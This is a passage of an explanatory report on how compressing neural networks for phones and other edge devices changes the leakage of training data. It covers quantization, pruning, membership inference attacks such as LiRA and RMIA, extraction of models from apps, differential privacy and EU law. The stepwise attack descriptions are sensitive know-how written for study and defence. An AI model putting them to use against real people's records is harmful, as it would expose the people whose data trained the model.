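# How compressing neural networks for edge devices changes the leakage of their training data

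## Why models are compressed for small devices, and what training data leakage means

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. During training, an algorithm feeds in examples, measures the network's errors and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce them. Large networks have billions of weights, which makes them easier to run in a data centre than on a phone. Engineers therefore compress a network before putting it on an edge device, which is a phone, sensor, vehicle computer or similar machine that runs a model locally with limited memory, computing power and energy. The main methods are quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning, which removes weights.

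Training also leaves traces of the training examples in the network. Training data leakage means that someone who has the finished network, or can only query it, can sometimes tell that a particular person's record was in the training data, or make a language model reproduce a passage it was trained on. Compression changes the numbers that hold these traces, so it may increase or reduce leakage, and which it will do is not obvious in advance. Rounding the numbers discards fine detail, some of which may concern single records, but several compression methods also reuse the training records, which could strengthen the traces.

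Training data leakage is separate from the privacy of the device's user. A model that runs on a phone keeps the owner's messages and photographs off a company's server. *Lever* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running language models on smartphones, puts this advantage first. Running the model locally does not protect the people whose medical records or letters were used to train the weights stored on the phone.

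### Why a large network does not fit

The size of a model file in bytes is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Three billion weights need 12 GB at 32 bits each, 6 GB at 16 bits, 3 GB at 8 bits and 1.5 GB at 4 bits. "Full precision" here describes a model before quantization, with weights stored as 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers.

Phones have little memory to spare for a model. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small language models, lists 8 GB of memory for the basic iPhone 17 and 12 GB for a Google Pixel 9, which the operating system and every open app share. The model also needs space for its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input) and, if it is a language model, for a cache of the text so far. A 6 GB model on an 8 GB phone leaves 2 GB for the operating system, apps, activations and any cache.

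Speed depends on memory too. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor reads a large share of the weights. When the weights don't fit in working memory, the processor must load them from flash storage, at about 5 GB per second. Wang and colleagues measured 1.08 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight model kept in flash on a OnePlus 12 phone, including 0.99 seconds spent moving weights. Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the amount of data to move.

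Actual files are somewhat larger than the arithmetic suggests. In *Large Models for Small Devices*, Das, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that a popular "4-bit" file format uses just under 5 bits per weight, which brings the 3-billion-weight model to nearly 1.9 GB. That still fits on a phone. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reports running and further training a model of this size at 4 bits on an iPhone 17 Pro. Far larger models can run on a phone if software fetches only the parts that each token needs. *Millie 2* (2026) describes a 177-billion-weight model that runs this way, though it takes up 56.3 GB of storage even after quantization.

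### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each weight by the nearest of a few allowed values. The standard scheme spaces those values evenly. For b bits and weights between a minimum and a maximum, Fu, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, give the step between neighbouring values, Δ, and the whole-number code q for a weight x as

Δ = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

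q = round(x / Δ) + z

where z, the zero-point, is the code that stands for a weight of exactly 0. The device stores q. To compute, it recovers an approximate weight, Δ × (q − z). Codes that fall outside the permitted range move to its nearest end.

Take a weight of 0.30 in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, a range of width 2:

| Bits | Allowed values | Step Δ | 0.30 / Δ | Rounded | Recovered weight |
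|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 2/255 ≈ 0.0078 | 38.25 | 38 | 0.298 |
| 4 | 16 | 2/15 ≈ 0.133 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 4 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding to 8 bits barely changes the weight. At 4 bits, a neighbouring weight of 0.25 also becomes 0.267, so the two become identical. At 2 bits, every weight between about −0.33 and 0.33 becomes zero. Some schemes go lower and allow only three values. As *MiCoPro* (2026), a design for low-precision hardware, explains, a choice among three values carries log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, so these schemes are called "1.58-bit".

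The range matters as much as the number of bits, because a single very large weight makes the step larger for all the others. One remedy is to compute Δ and z separately for smaller groups of weights. Per-tensor quantization uses one pair for a layer's whole weight table, while per-channel quantization uses one pair for each slice of the table. The file format that Das and colleagues tested divides the weights into blocks of 256 and subdivides each block further.

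Quantization methods differ in when the rounding happens. **Post-training quantization (PTQ)** quantizes a trained model without retraining it. The simplest version rounds every weight to the nearest allowed value and needs no data. More careful methods use a calibration set, a small sample of data, to measure how each rounding choice affects the output. AdaRound decides whether to round each weight up or down. At 4 bits, the weight of 0.30 may become 0.267 or 0.4, depending on which value changes the layer's output less when combined with the choices for the other weights. BRECQ makes these choices for several layers at once, since errors in one layer can offset errors in the next. OBC quantizes one weight at a time, starting with those whose rounding does the least harm.

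**Quantization-aware training (QAT)** trains or fine-tunes the model while simulating the rounding it will undergo. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training program usually keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights, uses the rounded version to compute each prediction, and applies the correction to the master copy. Small corrections can then add up until a weight rounds to the next allowed value. Because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, its slope is usually zero and can't be used to compute corrections. The common workaround, the straight-through estimator, computes them as if the function were a sloped straight line.

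Quantization methods also differ in which values they round. Weight-only quantization stores weights in few bits and converts them back for computation. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) notes that this saves space while still calculating at full precision. Weight-and-activation quantization also rounds the intermediate values, called activations, so that a chip can do the arithmetic in integers. W4A8, for example, means 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. Because activations depend on the input, engineers have to run data through the network to learn their range. Fixed-precision quantization uses the same number of bits in every layer, while mixed precision gives more bits to layers that are more sensitive to rounding. Two studies of "4-bit models" may therefore differ in any of these choices.

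### Pruning, weight clustering and distillation

Pruning usually runs in three stages, which Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, set out as follows:

1. Train a large network f(x; W), where x is an input and W the weights.
2. Choose a mask M, a list of ones and zeros as long as W, and multiply the two element by element. The result is f(x; M ⊙ W), in which every weight under a zero has vanished.
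3. Fine-tune the surviving weights, typically on the original training data, to win back lost accuracy.

Sparsity is the share of weights that the mask removes. At 70% sparsity, a network of 3 billion weights keeps 900 million. The simplest rule for choosing the mask removes the weights closest to zero. Other rules estimate how much removing each weight would raise the error, which requires data.

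Unstructured pruning removes individual weights. It can reach high sparsity, but it leaves zeros scattered through the weight tables, and Das and colleagues caution that speed and energy use improve only if the device's software or chip can take advantage of those zeros. Structured pruning removes whole filters, channels or units, which shrinks the tables, so the model runs faster on ordinary hardware. It is less precise, because it removes useful weights along with the rest of their group.

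Weight clustering sorts weights into groups with similar values and gives every weight in a group the same value. The file then stores a short list of the shared values and, for each weight, an index into that list. With 16 groups, each index takes 4 bits. The shared values need not be evenly spaced, unlike those in uniform quantization.

Distillation trains a new, smaller network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the large one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities (80% cat, 15% fox, and so on) and often from the correct labels too. The two networks need not share any weights.

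### Which steps reuse the training data

These techniques differ sharply in how much contact they have with the training records.

| Step | Data it uses |
|---|---|
| Rounding weights to the nearest value | None |
| PTQ with calibration | A small sample, often from the training set |
| QAT | Usually the whole training set, over many passes |
| Removing the smallest weights | None |
| Fine-tuning after pruning | Usually the whole training set, again over many passes |
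| Weight clustering | None for the grouping; training data if fine-tuning follows |
| Distillation | The examples on which the student imitates the teacher, often the original training set |

*Bits for Privacy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,024 calibration images in its PTQ experiments, all deliberately drawn from the model's own training data. Outside images would have influenced the quantized model without counting as training data, which would have made leakage harder to measure accurately.

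Fine-tuning a pruned model often reuses the original training records, but it doesn't have to. Das and colleagues repaired pruned language models by training small add-on weight tables for 100 steps on Wikipedia text, without access to the models' original training text. This kind of repair doesn't train the model on the original records again, though the new text also becomes training data. Yuan and Zhang expected the usual procedure, pruning followed by fine-tuning on the original records, to increase leakage because it trains the network on those records again and because the network must perform the same task with fewer weights. Neither reason applies to a model whose weights have only been rounded.

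### Why networks memorize records

A network with billions of weights can store much more than general rules. Standard networks can learn a data set with entirely random labels, a result that *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites as background to its attack. Random labels follow no rule, so the networks must memorize them.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, gives the idea a testable form. A learning algorithm has memorized the label of a record if the model predicts that label when the record is in the training data and would be unlikely to predict it otherwise. Later work by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang turned this into a score:

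memorization = Pr(correct label, record included) − Pr(correct label, record left out)

with both probabilities taken over many training runs. If 95% of networks trained with a certain photograph label it correctly, and 20% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.75. A typical photograph of a cat scores near zero, because the other cats teach the network all it needs. High scores gather on atypical and difficult examples, according to *APEX* (2026), a work on probing networks through their activations.

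Feldman's explanation is that data have a long tail of rare cases. If only one training image shows a certain odd way of writing the digit 3, the network will recognize the next such 3 only if it has kept something of that image. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) supports this with an experiment. It trained an image classifier on a photograph collection in which some classes are deliberately scarce, once normally and once with a penalty that stops memorization. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while performance on classes with plenty of images sometimes improved and sometimes did not. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) regards it as unclear whether the proofs that memorization is necessary apply to typical data sets.

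Leakage therefore affects some people more than others. The most exposed records belong to unusual people, such as a patient with a rare disease rather than one with a cold, and a measurement averaged over everyone can miss their greater exposure.

### Membership inference

A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The attacker already has the record and learns only whether it is a member, but that can be sensitive. If the training data came from patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record is a member reveals their diagnosis.

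Researchers study the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model on randomly drawn records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of those records or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker has to say which it is. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives each label. With white-box access, the attacker also sees the weights and internal values, as anyone holding the model file can. Jebreel and colleagues (2026) re-examine LiRA, the leading black-box attack, in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They describe the gain from white-box access as marginal, because a record's loss (the measure of error that training minimizes) is already the best single clue to membership.

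The simplest attack labels every record with a low loss a member of the training set. It fails because some records, such as a clear picture of a ship, have a low loss whether or not the network trained on them. Better attacks test whether the loss is low for that particular record, using shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to learn how members and non-members differ.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, from Carlini and colleagues, works like this:

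1. Train many shadow models, 256 in most of their experiments, so that half have the target record in their training data and half do not.
2. Note the probability p that each shadow model gives the record's correct label, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that had the record and another to those that did not.
4. Query the real model and divide the height of the first curve at the observed value by the height of the second. A large ratio points to membership.

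Suppose the curves for an unusual picture centre on 6 for models trained with it and 2 for models trained without it, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the real model's score is 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, the ratio is about 55 to 1 in favour of membership. For an easy picture, both curves might centre on 6, so the same score would give a ratio of 1 and provide no evidence either way. An "offline" version of the attack needs less computation because it trains only models without the picture, then tests whether the real model is unusually confident by comparison.

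Training hundreds of shadow models takes a lot of computation. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced RMIA, an attack that can work with as few as one, which it calls a reference model. RMIA divides the real model's probability for the target record's correct label by the average probability from the reference models. It does the same for many random records from the population. The score is the share of random records whose ratio the target's exceeds by a chosen margin. If the target's ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and only 30 of 1,000 random records have a higher one, the score at the lowest margin is 0.97. With one or two reference models, RMIA found two to four times as many members as earlier attacks at low error rates. Zarifzadeh and colleagues claim that it is the stronger attack at any computing budget. Jebreel and colleagues disagree,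 and rate LiRA as stronger once more than 128 shadow models are available. The disagreement matters when studies of compressed models use different attacks, because a weak attack can make a leaky model look safe.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The share of correct guesses an attack makes on an equal mix of members and non-members, where random guessing scores 50%, is a poor measure of its success. Carlini and colleagues showed why with an example like the following.

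Two attacks with the same accuracy can reveal different amounts about who was in the training data. In a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, suppose attack A recognizes 20 members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. It gets 20 + 990 = 1,010 answers right on average, an accuracy of 50.5%. Attack B is never certain and has a 50.5% chance of being right about each person. Both look harmless by accuracy, but A exposes 20 people beyond doubt, while nearly half the people B names as members are non-members.

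The true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate (TPR at 0.1% FPR) distinguishes the two attacks. It is the share of members an attack identifies when it mislabels only 1 in 1,000 non-members as members. In the example, this allows one false positive. Attack A then finds at least 20 members, a TPR of at least 2%, while Attack B finds about one.

Real attacks can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes, Carlini and colleagues found that the crude loss attack had an accuracy of 78.0% but a TPR of 0.0% at 0.1% FPR. At the same FPR, an older attack that concentrates on outliers identified 4.7% of members, although its accuracy was only 54.5%, and LiRA identified 27.6%. A study that reports only average accuracy before and after compression could therefore miss a change in the cases that matter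 most.

The stricter measure has weaknesses of its own. Precision, the share of accusations that are correct, depends on how common members are:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the share of members among the candidates. Attack A's figures, a TPR of 2% and an FPR of 0.1%, give a precision of 95% when half the candidates are members and 17% when one in a hundred is. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) recalculated published results with a more realistic, smaller share of members and found that only 16 of 61 pairs of attack and data set kept a precision of at least 95%.

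An attack's success also depends on how overfitted the network is, meaning how much more confident it is on training records than on new ones. Many experiments use heavily overfitted networks. Jebreel and colleagues attacked one trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, and LiRA reached a TPR of 10.3% at 0.1% FPR. Standard remedies for overfitting cut that to 2.7%. Starting from a network already trained on other images cut it to 0.5%, and the network's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. These differences are larger than many compression methods could produce, so a comparison of leakage before and after compression is hard to interpret unless it also reports how overfitted the original model was.

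Very low error rates are hard to measure. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out that reliable figures require a very large number of shadow models. They also note that most studies pool many people's scores, which gives an error rate that may not hold for any one person. Small differences in TPR between two models may therefore be unreliable, though average accuracy is still a poor measure.

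### Extraction of training text

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls membership inference the most general form of leakage and ranks two attacks as stronger: attribute inference, where the attacker knows part of a record and works out the rest, and data extraction, where the attacker recovers whole records. For language models, the clearest case is verbatim extraction, making a model reproduce a passage of its training data word for word. A tester might supply the first lines of a document and check whether the model continues with the actual next lines.

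An attacker who does not know the training text has the harder task of generating a large amount of output and then separating memorized passages from invented ones, which membership inference can help do. Because nearly all the candidate passages are invented, even a modest false positive rate would produce more false positives than correct identifications. This is one more reason to judge attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1% or below.

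### Differential privacy

Attacks can show that a model leaks. They cannot show that it does not, because a better attack may come along. Differential privacy (DP) approaches the problem from the other side, with a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the distribution of trained models. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in a single record, and let S be any set of possible models. A randomized training method T satisfies DP with parameters ε and δ if

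Pr(T(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(T(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every such pair of data sets and every S. A small ε means that the model would have come out much the same without you. The second parameter, δ, is a tiny allowance for failure.

Differential privacy limits the TPR of any possible membership attack to e^ε × FPR + δ. With ε = 1 and an FPR of 0.1%, no attacker can identify more than about 0.27% of members, plus δ. With ε = 8 and the same FPR, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it doesn't constrain attacks, though actual attacks may still perform poorly.

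The usual way to get the guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified training procedure that, at each step, limits the size of the correction any single record can contribute, then adds random noise to the total. This lowers accuracy, most of all on rare cases. According to *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), this is because a network can recognize atypical records only by memorizing them, which the noise prevents. Jebreel and colleagues consider a guarantee meaningful at ε of 1 or less and say the loss of accuracy has kept DP out of many real systems.

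A DP guarantee survives any later processing that does not use the training data. An engineer can therefore round the weights of a DP-trained model to 4 bits, or delete the smallest ones, and the same ε still holds. Calibrating or fine-tuning the model on the original records uses the data again, so it needs its own noise and privacy budget.

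## What is known about models on real devices

In practice, how much leakage from compressed models matters depends on which models companies ship and who can obtain them. There is fairly good public evidence on both points. Phone makers ship language models with 2 to 4 bits per weight, and researchers have repeatedly copied models off ordinary devices. However, there is no public evidence that anyone has used a copied model to learn about the people in its training data.

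### Savings in size, speed and energy

Das and colleagues measured the file sizes of three language models with about a billion weights each, in megabytes:

| Model | 16-bit | "8-bit" | "5-bit" | "4-bit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 1,446 | 774 | 551 | 508 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,099 | 1,116 | 746 | 638 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,914 | 1,020 | 812 | 769 |

At 4 bits the files are 60% to 70% smaller, short of the 75% that the bit widths alone would suggest.

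The gain in speed is less clear. Das and colleagues timed only quantized language models, so their results don't show how much faster a 4-bit model runs than a 16-bit one. Using fewer bits did not reliably make these models faster. On a laptop's graphics chip, Qwen3.5 took 0.13 seconds per question at 8 bits, 0.12 at 5 and 0.16 at 4. The hardware affected speed far more. Averaged over the three models at 4 bits, a question took 0.13 seconds on the graphics chip, 0.61 on an ordinary processor and 8.91 on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer.

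When Das and colleagues pruned just 1% of the units in one part of each layer of the Qwen3.5 language model, its 4-bit file grew from 508 MB to 612 MB. Some of the pruned weight tables no longer divided evenly into the format's blocks of 256, so the conversion software stored them at higher precision. The model's score on a reading test fell from 84 to 65 out of 100. Pruned models also ran slower in every controlled comparison on an ordinary processor, partly because their files were larger and partly because the damaged models often gave longer answers.

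Results differed for six image models that label every pixel of a photograph. Structured pruning cut their file sizes by 62% on average, though one model's accuracy dropped from 75% to 55%. The toolkit's default quantization reduced file sizes by less than 1% because it could not fully quantize these models. Engineers would therefore have good reason to quantize language models and prune image models, so leakage results for those pairings are the most relevant to real products.

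Das and colleagues survey studies that measured energy use, though they did not measure it themselves. MobileQuant halved the power a Snapdragon phone chip needed to process a prompt by rounding activations to 8 bits instead of 16, with weights at 8 bits in both cases. A pruning method improved energy efficiency 46-fold on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a tiny microcontroller board, but only when combined with purpose-built software.

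### Bit widths in commercial use

The most detailed public account of a commercial phone model comes from Apple (2025). Its on-device language model has about 3 billion weights, which Apple compressed to 2 bits each with quantization-aware training (QAT). At that size, 3 billion weights take up about 0.75 GB. The embedding table, which turns each token into numbers, uses 4 bits per weight, and the cache of the text so far uses 8 bits per value. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scheme as a form of weight clustering, but Apple's report is the better authority on its product.

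Apple's four allowed values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a scale that training adjusts. Apple found that this set made training smoother than −2, −1, 0 and 1.

The amount of training done during compression is important for leakage. Apple's QAT repeated the original model's training stages with fewer iterations. Apple then added small trainable weight tables to recover lost quality and fine-tuned them with the same data recipe as the base model. Apple therefore probably trained the compressed model on many of the original records again.

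In 2026 Apple announced two successors, also compressed with QAT, but did not give their bit widths. One has 3 billion weights. The other has 20 billion, which stay in flash storage while the phone loads 1 to 4 billion of them for each request.

Other companies mostly use 4 bits. Google's Gemini Nano shipped at 4 bits, according to *On-Device Language Models* (2024). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that by 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run 4-bit models with up to about 4 billion weights. Meta quantized its Llama 3.2 models for phones using both QAT and post-training quantization (PTQ), so two quantized versions of the same model may have had very different exposure to training data.

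Mobile toolkits offer a wider choice. Apple's dedicated AI chip accepts clustered weights with indexes of 2, 4, 6 or 8 bits, according to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026). For Android, *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) tested two common 4-bit formats, one of which uses calibration data chosen to resemble the original training data. The two versions of *Millie 2*, a research system, average 2.54 and 1.66 bits per weight.

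Language models are only a small part of what a phone runs. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems, used for tasks such as sorting text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging. Only 262 were labelled as using reduced-precision storage, and some of those were 16-bit files, which this report treats as full precision. Many small models fit on a phone without aggressive compression.

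### What changes when the owner holds the file

A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit queries, hide the probabilities behind each answer, log suspicious use and withdraw the model. It gives up most of this control when it ships the model file. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on phone models, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who work from the model file more realistic than attackers who must control another user's inputs. An attacker can install the app on their own phone and study it for as long as they like.

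Since white-box access adds little to membership inference, being able to query a model freely may matter more than being able to read its weights. Testing whether one record was in the training data takes few queries, but extracting unknown text can require a huge amount of output. A server operator might notice and block this, whereas a phone's owner can generate the output in private. People can query some models freely without opening the model file, since Apple lets app developers send requests to its on-device language model.

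Correcting a shipped model is also harder. Agyemang and colleagues describe three ways in which models reach Apple devices: inside the operating system, as separately packaged variants, and as downloads on demand. Models inside the operating system change only when the owner installs a system update. Some files stay unchanged for years. Four of the six message-filter files on an iPhone X running iOS 16.7 were byte-for-byte identical to files in iOS 26.1.

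Models on sensors and industrial machines can be harder to protect than those on phones. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, note that the built-in software on these devices may go unpatched for long periods, and that unreliable connections reduce central logging. Even a quick update can't remove copies of the model that people have already made. If a company deletes someone's record from the training data and retrains, the old model still contains any traces of that record, and anyone who keeps both versions can compare them.

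### How many models people can read

The best-known count of unprotected models comes from *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), which analysed 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American app markets. Of the apps that used on-device machine learning, 41% left their models unprotected. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), the same researchers could still extract models from 66% of the apps that used protection. If those apps were typical, about 80% of apps with on-device machine learning had models that could be copied (41% plus 66% of the remaining 59%).

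DeMistify, a later tool, automatically extracts models from phone apps and could run 83% of the models, according to *NeuroDeX*. Because this figure is a share of models rather than apps, it can't show whether protection has improved since 2020.

In the newest census, which covers models that Apple itself supplies, Agyemang and colleagues found that 368 of the 1,137 files (32%) exposed their weights without encryption. The true share of readable files may be higher, because the automatic scan could not interpret every format and the researchers recognized no encryption in any file. Some of the evidence is also weak. Of the 281 blocks of weights that the scan classed as readable, 43 passed only because every sampled value was the same, and a stricter test would have rejected them. The total also counts copies of the same model on different Apple systems separately, so it is not the number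 of distinct models.

Quantization did not protect these files. Agyemang and colleagues found 8-bit and 16-bit weights as easy to interpret as 32-bit ones, because the file also holds the information needed to convert the quantized values back into approximate weights. Rounding the weights may remove traces of training records, but it doesn't conceal any that remain.

Encryption makes a model harder to copy but not impossible, because the phone has to decrypt the model to run it, and someone with full control of the phone may be able to capture it then. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) reports that researchers recovered the model in Android's SafetyCore service without having to do this. Huang and colleagues caution that a model file on a phone can't always be turned into a usable model, because unusual encryption or custom software can prevent a complete recovery.

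### Side channels and secure hardware

A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as power use or activity in a processor's fast memory, that reveals something about what the processor is doing. Huang and colleagues describe experiments that used power measurements to work out the architecture of a neural network on a phone, meaning the type and arrangement of its layers. Experiments on processor memory recovered similar details. Huang and colleagues consider such attacks practical on a device the attacker controls, but less realistic against another person's phone.

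An attacker who knew the architecture could build more realistic shadow models, but could not tell from the architecture alone who was in the training data. An attacker who can copy the model file does not need a side channel.

Secure hardware keeps part of a processor's work separate from the rest of the device, including the operating system. Without it, an attacker who takes over the core of the operating system can steal the model's weights and what the user types. *FlexServe* (2026) was designed to address this danger. But Sen and Dasgupta point out that secure hardware slows computation, remains open to some side channels and is missing from many small chips.

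To save time, some designs run only part of a model in the secure area and leave disguised weights outside it. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that recovered such weights by comparing them with the public model that the private one was fine-tuned from. Secure hardware can only restrict access to the weights, so black-box attacks remain possible if the device's owner can still send queries and see the answers.

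### From a readable file to a person's data

These studies all show that outsiders can reach a model, but none recovered a person's training record from one. Agyemang and colleagues neither collected nor inspected user data. Huang and colleagues sort attacks on phone models into five categories, none of which is training data leakage: misleading inputs, hidden triggers, altered weights, model theft and attacks that waste energy. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 works and found that half of the proposed defences protect the developer's intellectual property.

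There is no known public case of someone identifying or recovering a person's training record from a compressed model on a commercial phone, sensor or vehicle. This is weak evidence of safety, because someone who succeeded in private would have little reason to announce it, and the attack would leave no record on the company's servers.

Researchers would also struggle to confirm that a membership attack had worked, because they need to know which records were in the training data, and companies rarely publish that list. Nearly all the evidence on compression and leakage therefore comes from models that researchers trained themselves, or from open models whose training data are known. Verbatim extraction is easier to check, because a long and distinctive passage may match a page on the web.

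The harm from leakage would also depend on the training data. Apple says that it doesn't train its language models on private user data or user interactions, and that it filters out certain kinds of personal information. The training data include web pages, which can name people, so leakage could still expose information about them, but this would differ from a leak of private messages.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* that compression can make a model more or less secure while preserving its performance. Testing the original model therefore can't establish how secure the compressed version is, and they conclude that developers should test the version they ship.

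### Whether a distributed model is personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information relating to an identifiable person. If a model's weights count as such information, a company needs a legal basis to distribute them, and the people they relate to may have rights over them, including a right to deletion.

In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone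 else is reasonably likely to use. They may weigh evidence such as tests of the model's resistance to membership inference and to reproducing training text.

Under the opinion, a public model may also need stronger evidence that it resists attacks than one that only a company's employees can use. A model on millions of phones is closer to the public case, even if its maker never meant to publish the weights. Compression has no fixed legal effect under this approach. A 4-bit version might pass where the original fails, or the reverse, depending on what attacks can recover from each.

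In September 2025, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that data stripped of names are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. This can depend on whether the holder has realistic means of identifying people. The case did not involve AI models, but under its reasoning the same weights might be personal data for a developer who still has the training records and not for a phone owner who cannot connect the weights to anyone.

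## What theory says about compression and leakage

A 4-bit copy of a model has an eighth as many bits as the 32-bit original, so it seems the copy should also hold less information about the training data. This is clearly true in the extreme case described in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), in which an attacker hides training data in the lowest-order bits of each weight, where changes barely affect accuracy. By using 16 bits in each of a million weights, the attacker can hide 2 MB of data. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would destroy nearly all of it.

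Ordinary training leaves traces of a record that can survive rounding, because they aren't confined to the last digits of the weights. Suppose that including one record moves each of a million weights by 0.001, and that the allowed 4-bit values are 0.133 apart. About one weight in 133 then crosses a rounding boundary, so some 7,500 of the stored codes differ. An attacker would still have to distinguish these differences from the random variation between training runs. The compressed model's smaller size doesn't prevent it from leaking membership either, since whether a record was in the training data is a single yes-or-no fact.

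### Why rounding cannot help the best white-box attacker

Let D be the training data, W the trained weights and Q a rounding rule that uses no training data. Everything the quantized weights Q(W) contain about D must have come through W. A basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

I(D; Q(W)) ≤ I(D; W)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, apply this rule to the rounding of any existing list of numbers.

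For membership inference there is a direct proof:

1. Take any attack that works on the quantized weights.
2. Someone who holds the full-precision weights can round them and run the same attack.
3. That person makes the same guesses, with the same true and false positive rates.

At any false positive rate, the best attack on the original weights therefore finds at least as many members as the best attack on the rounded ones. The same holds for clustering the weights or deleting the smallest ones, provided no fine-tuning follows. If rounding appears to bring back data that a developer had deleted from a model, the full-precision weights must still have contained traces of that data.

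The argument does not show how much rounding reduces leakage. The reduction could be zero, and at 8 bits there is little reason to expect a large one. The argument also concerns the best possible attacker, whereas real attackers use imperfect methods that may work better on the rounded model than on the original.

A real attack can also fail on a quantized model that still leaks. Liu and Zhu tried an attack that reconstructs a typical image of a person by following the gradient of the network's error. The gradient was zero on one 8-bit palmprint classifier, and the software could not compute it on another. Rounding blocked this search method, but that does not show that it removed the information. An attacker might get around this with the straight-through estimator that engineers use in quantization-aware training (QAT).

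### Black-box attackers gain a second model

A black-box attacker sees only a model's predictions, and rounding changes the computation that produces them. Liu and Zhu point out that the original model's predictions alone generally do not determine the quantized model's predictions, so the data-processing argument does not apply to this attacker.

Consider a toy model whose only output is the sum of two weights:

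| | Original weights | Original output | 4-bit weights | Quantized output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record included | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.267, 0.267 | 0.533 |
| Record left out | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.4, 0.267 | 0.667 |

The original output is the same in both cases, but the quantized output reveals which case holds. This does not contradict the white-box result, because anyone holding the original weights could already tell the two cases apart. A black-box attacker gains new information only when the company releases the compressed version. An attacker who can query both versions has at least as much information as one who can query only one. Liu and Zhu cite CompLeak, a study in which combining the two versions strengthened membership inference.

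How much can black-box leakage change? Liu and Zhu prove a limit for a related quantity, the mutual information between an input and a class drawn at random according to the model's output probabilities. For M classes, the change is at most

2 × [E × log(M − 1) + h(E)], with h(E) = −E log E − (1 − E) log(1 − E)

where E is an upper limit on the average shift in the probabilities, and must be no more than 1 − 1/M. In an idealized case with 50 classes and E equal to the rounding step for weights between −1 and 1, the formula allows a change of 0.15 nats at 8 bits and 1.82 nats at 4 bits. (A nat is about 1.44 bits of information, and the largest possible value here is 3.91 nats.) On a real palmprint classifier, Liu and Zhu's estimates barely moved at 8 and 6 bits. At 4 bits they fell from 3.77 nats to 3.25, or to 2.66 when activations were also rounded.

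These figures concern information about the input picture, not about which pictures were in the training data. Small shifts in probability could still strengthen or weaken a membership attack if they differ between members and non-members. For example, when a probability rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, LiRA's converted value rises from 6.9 to 9.2.

### Compression that uses the records again

The white-box argument also fails when compression reuses the training data, because the compressed weights then depend on both W and D. Someone who holds only W can't reproduce them.

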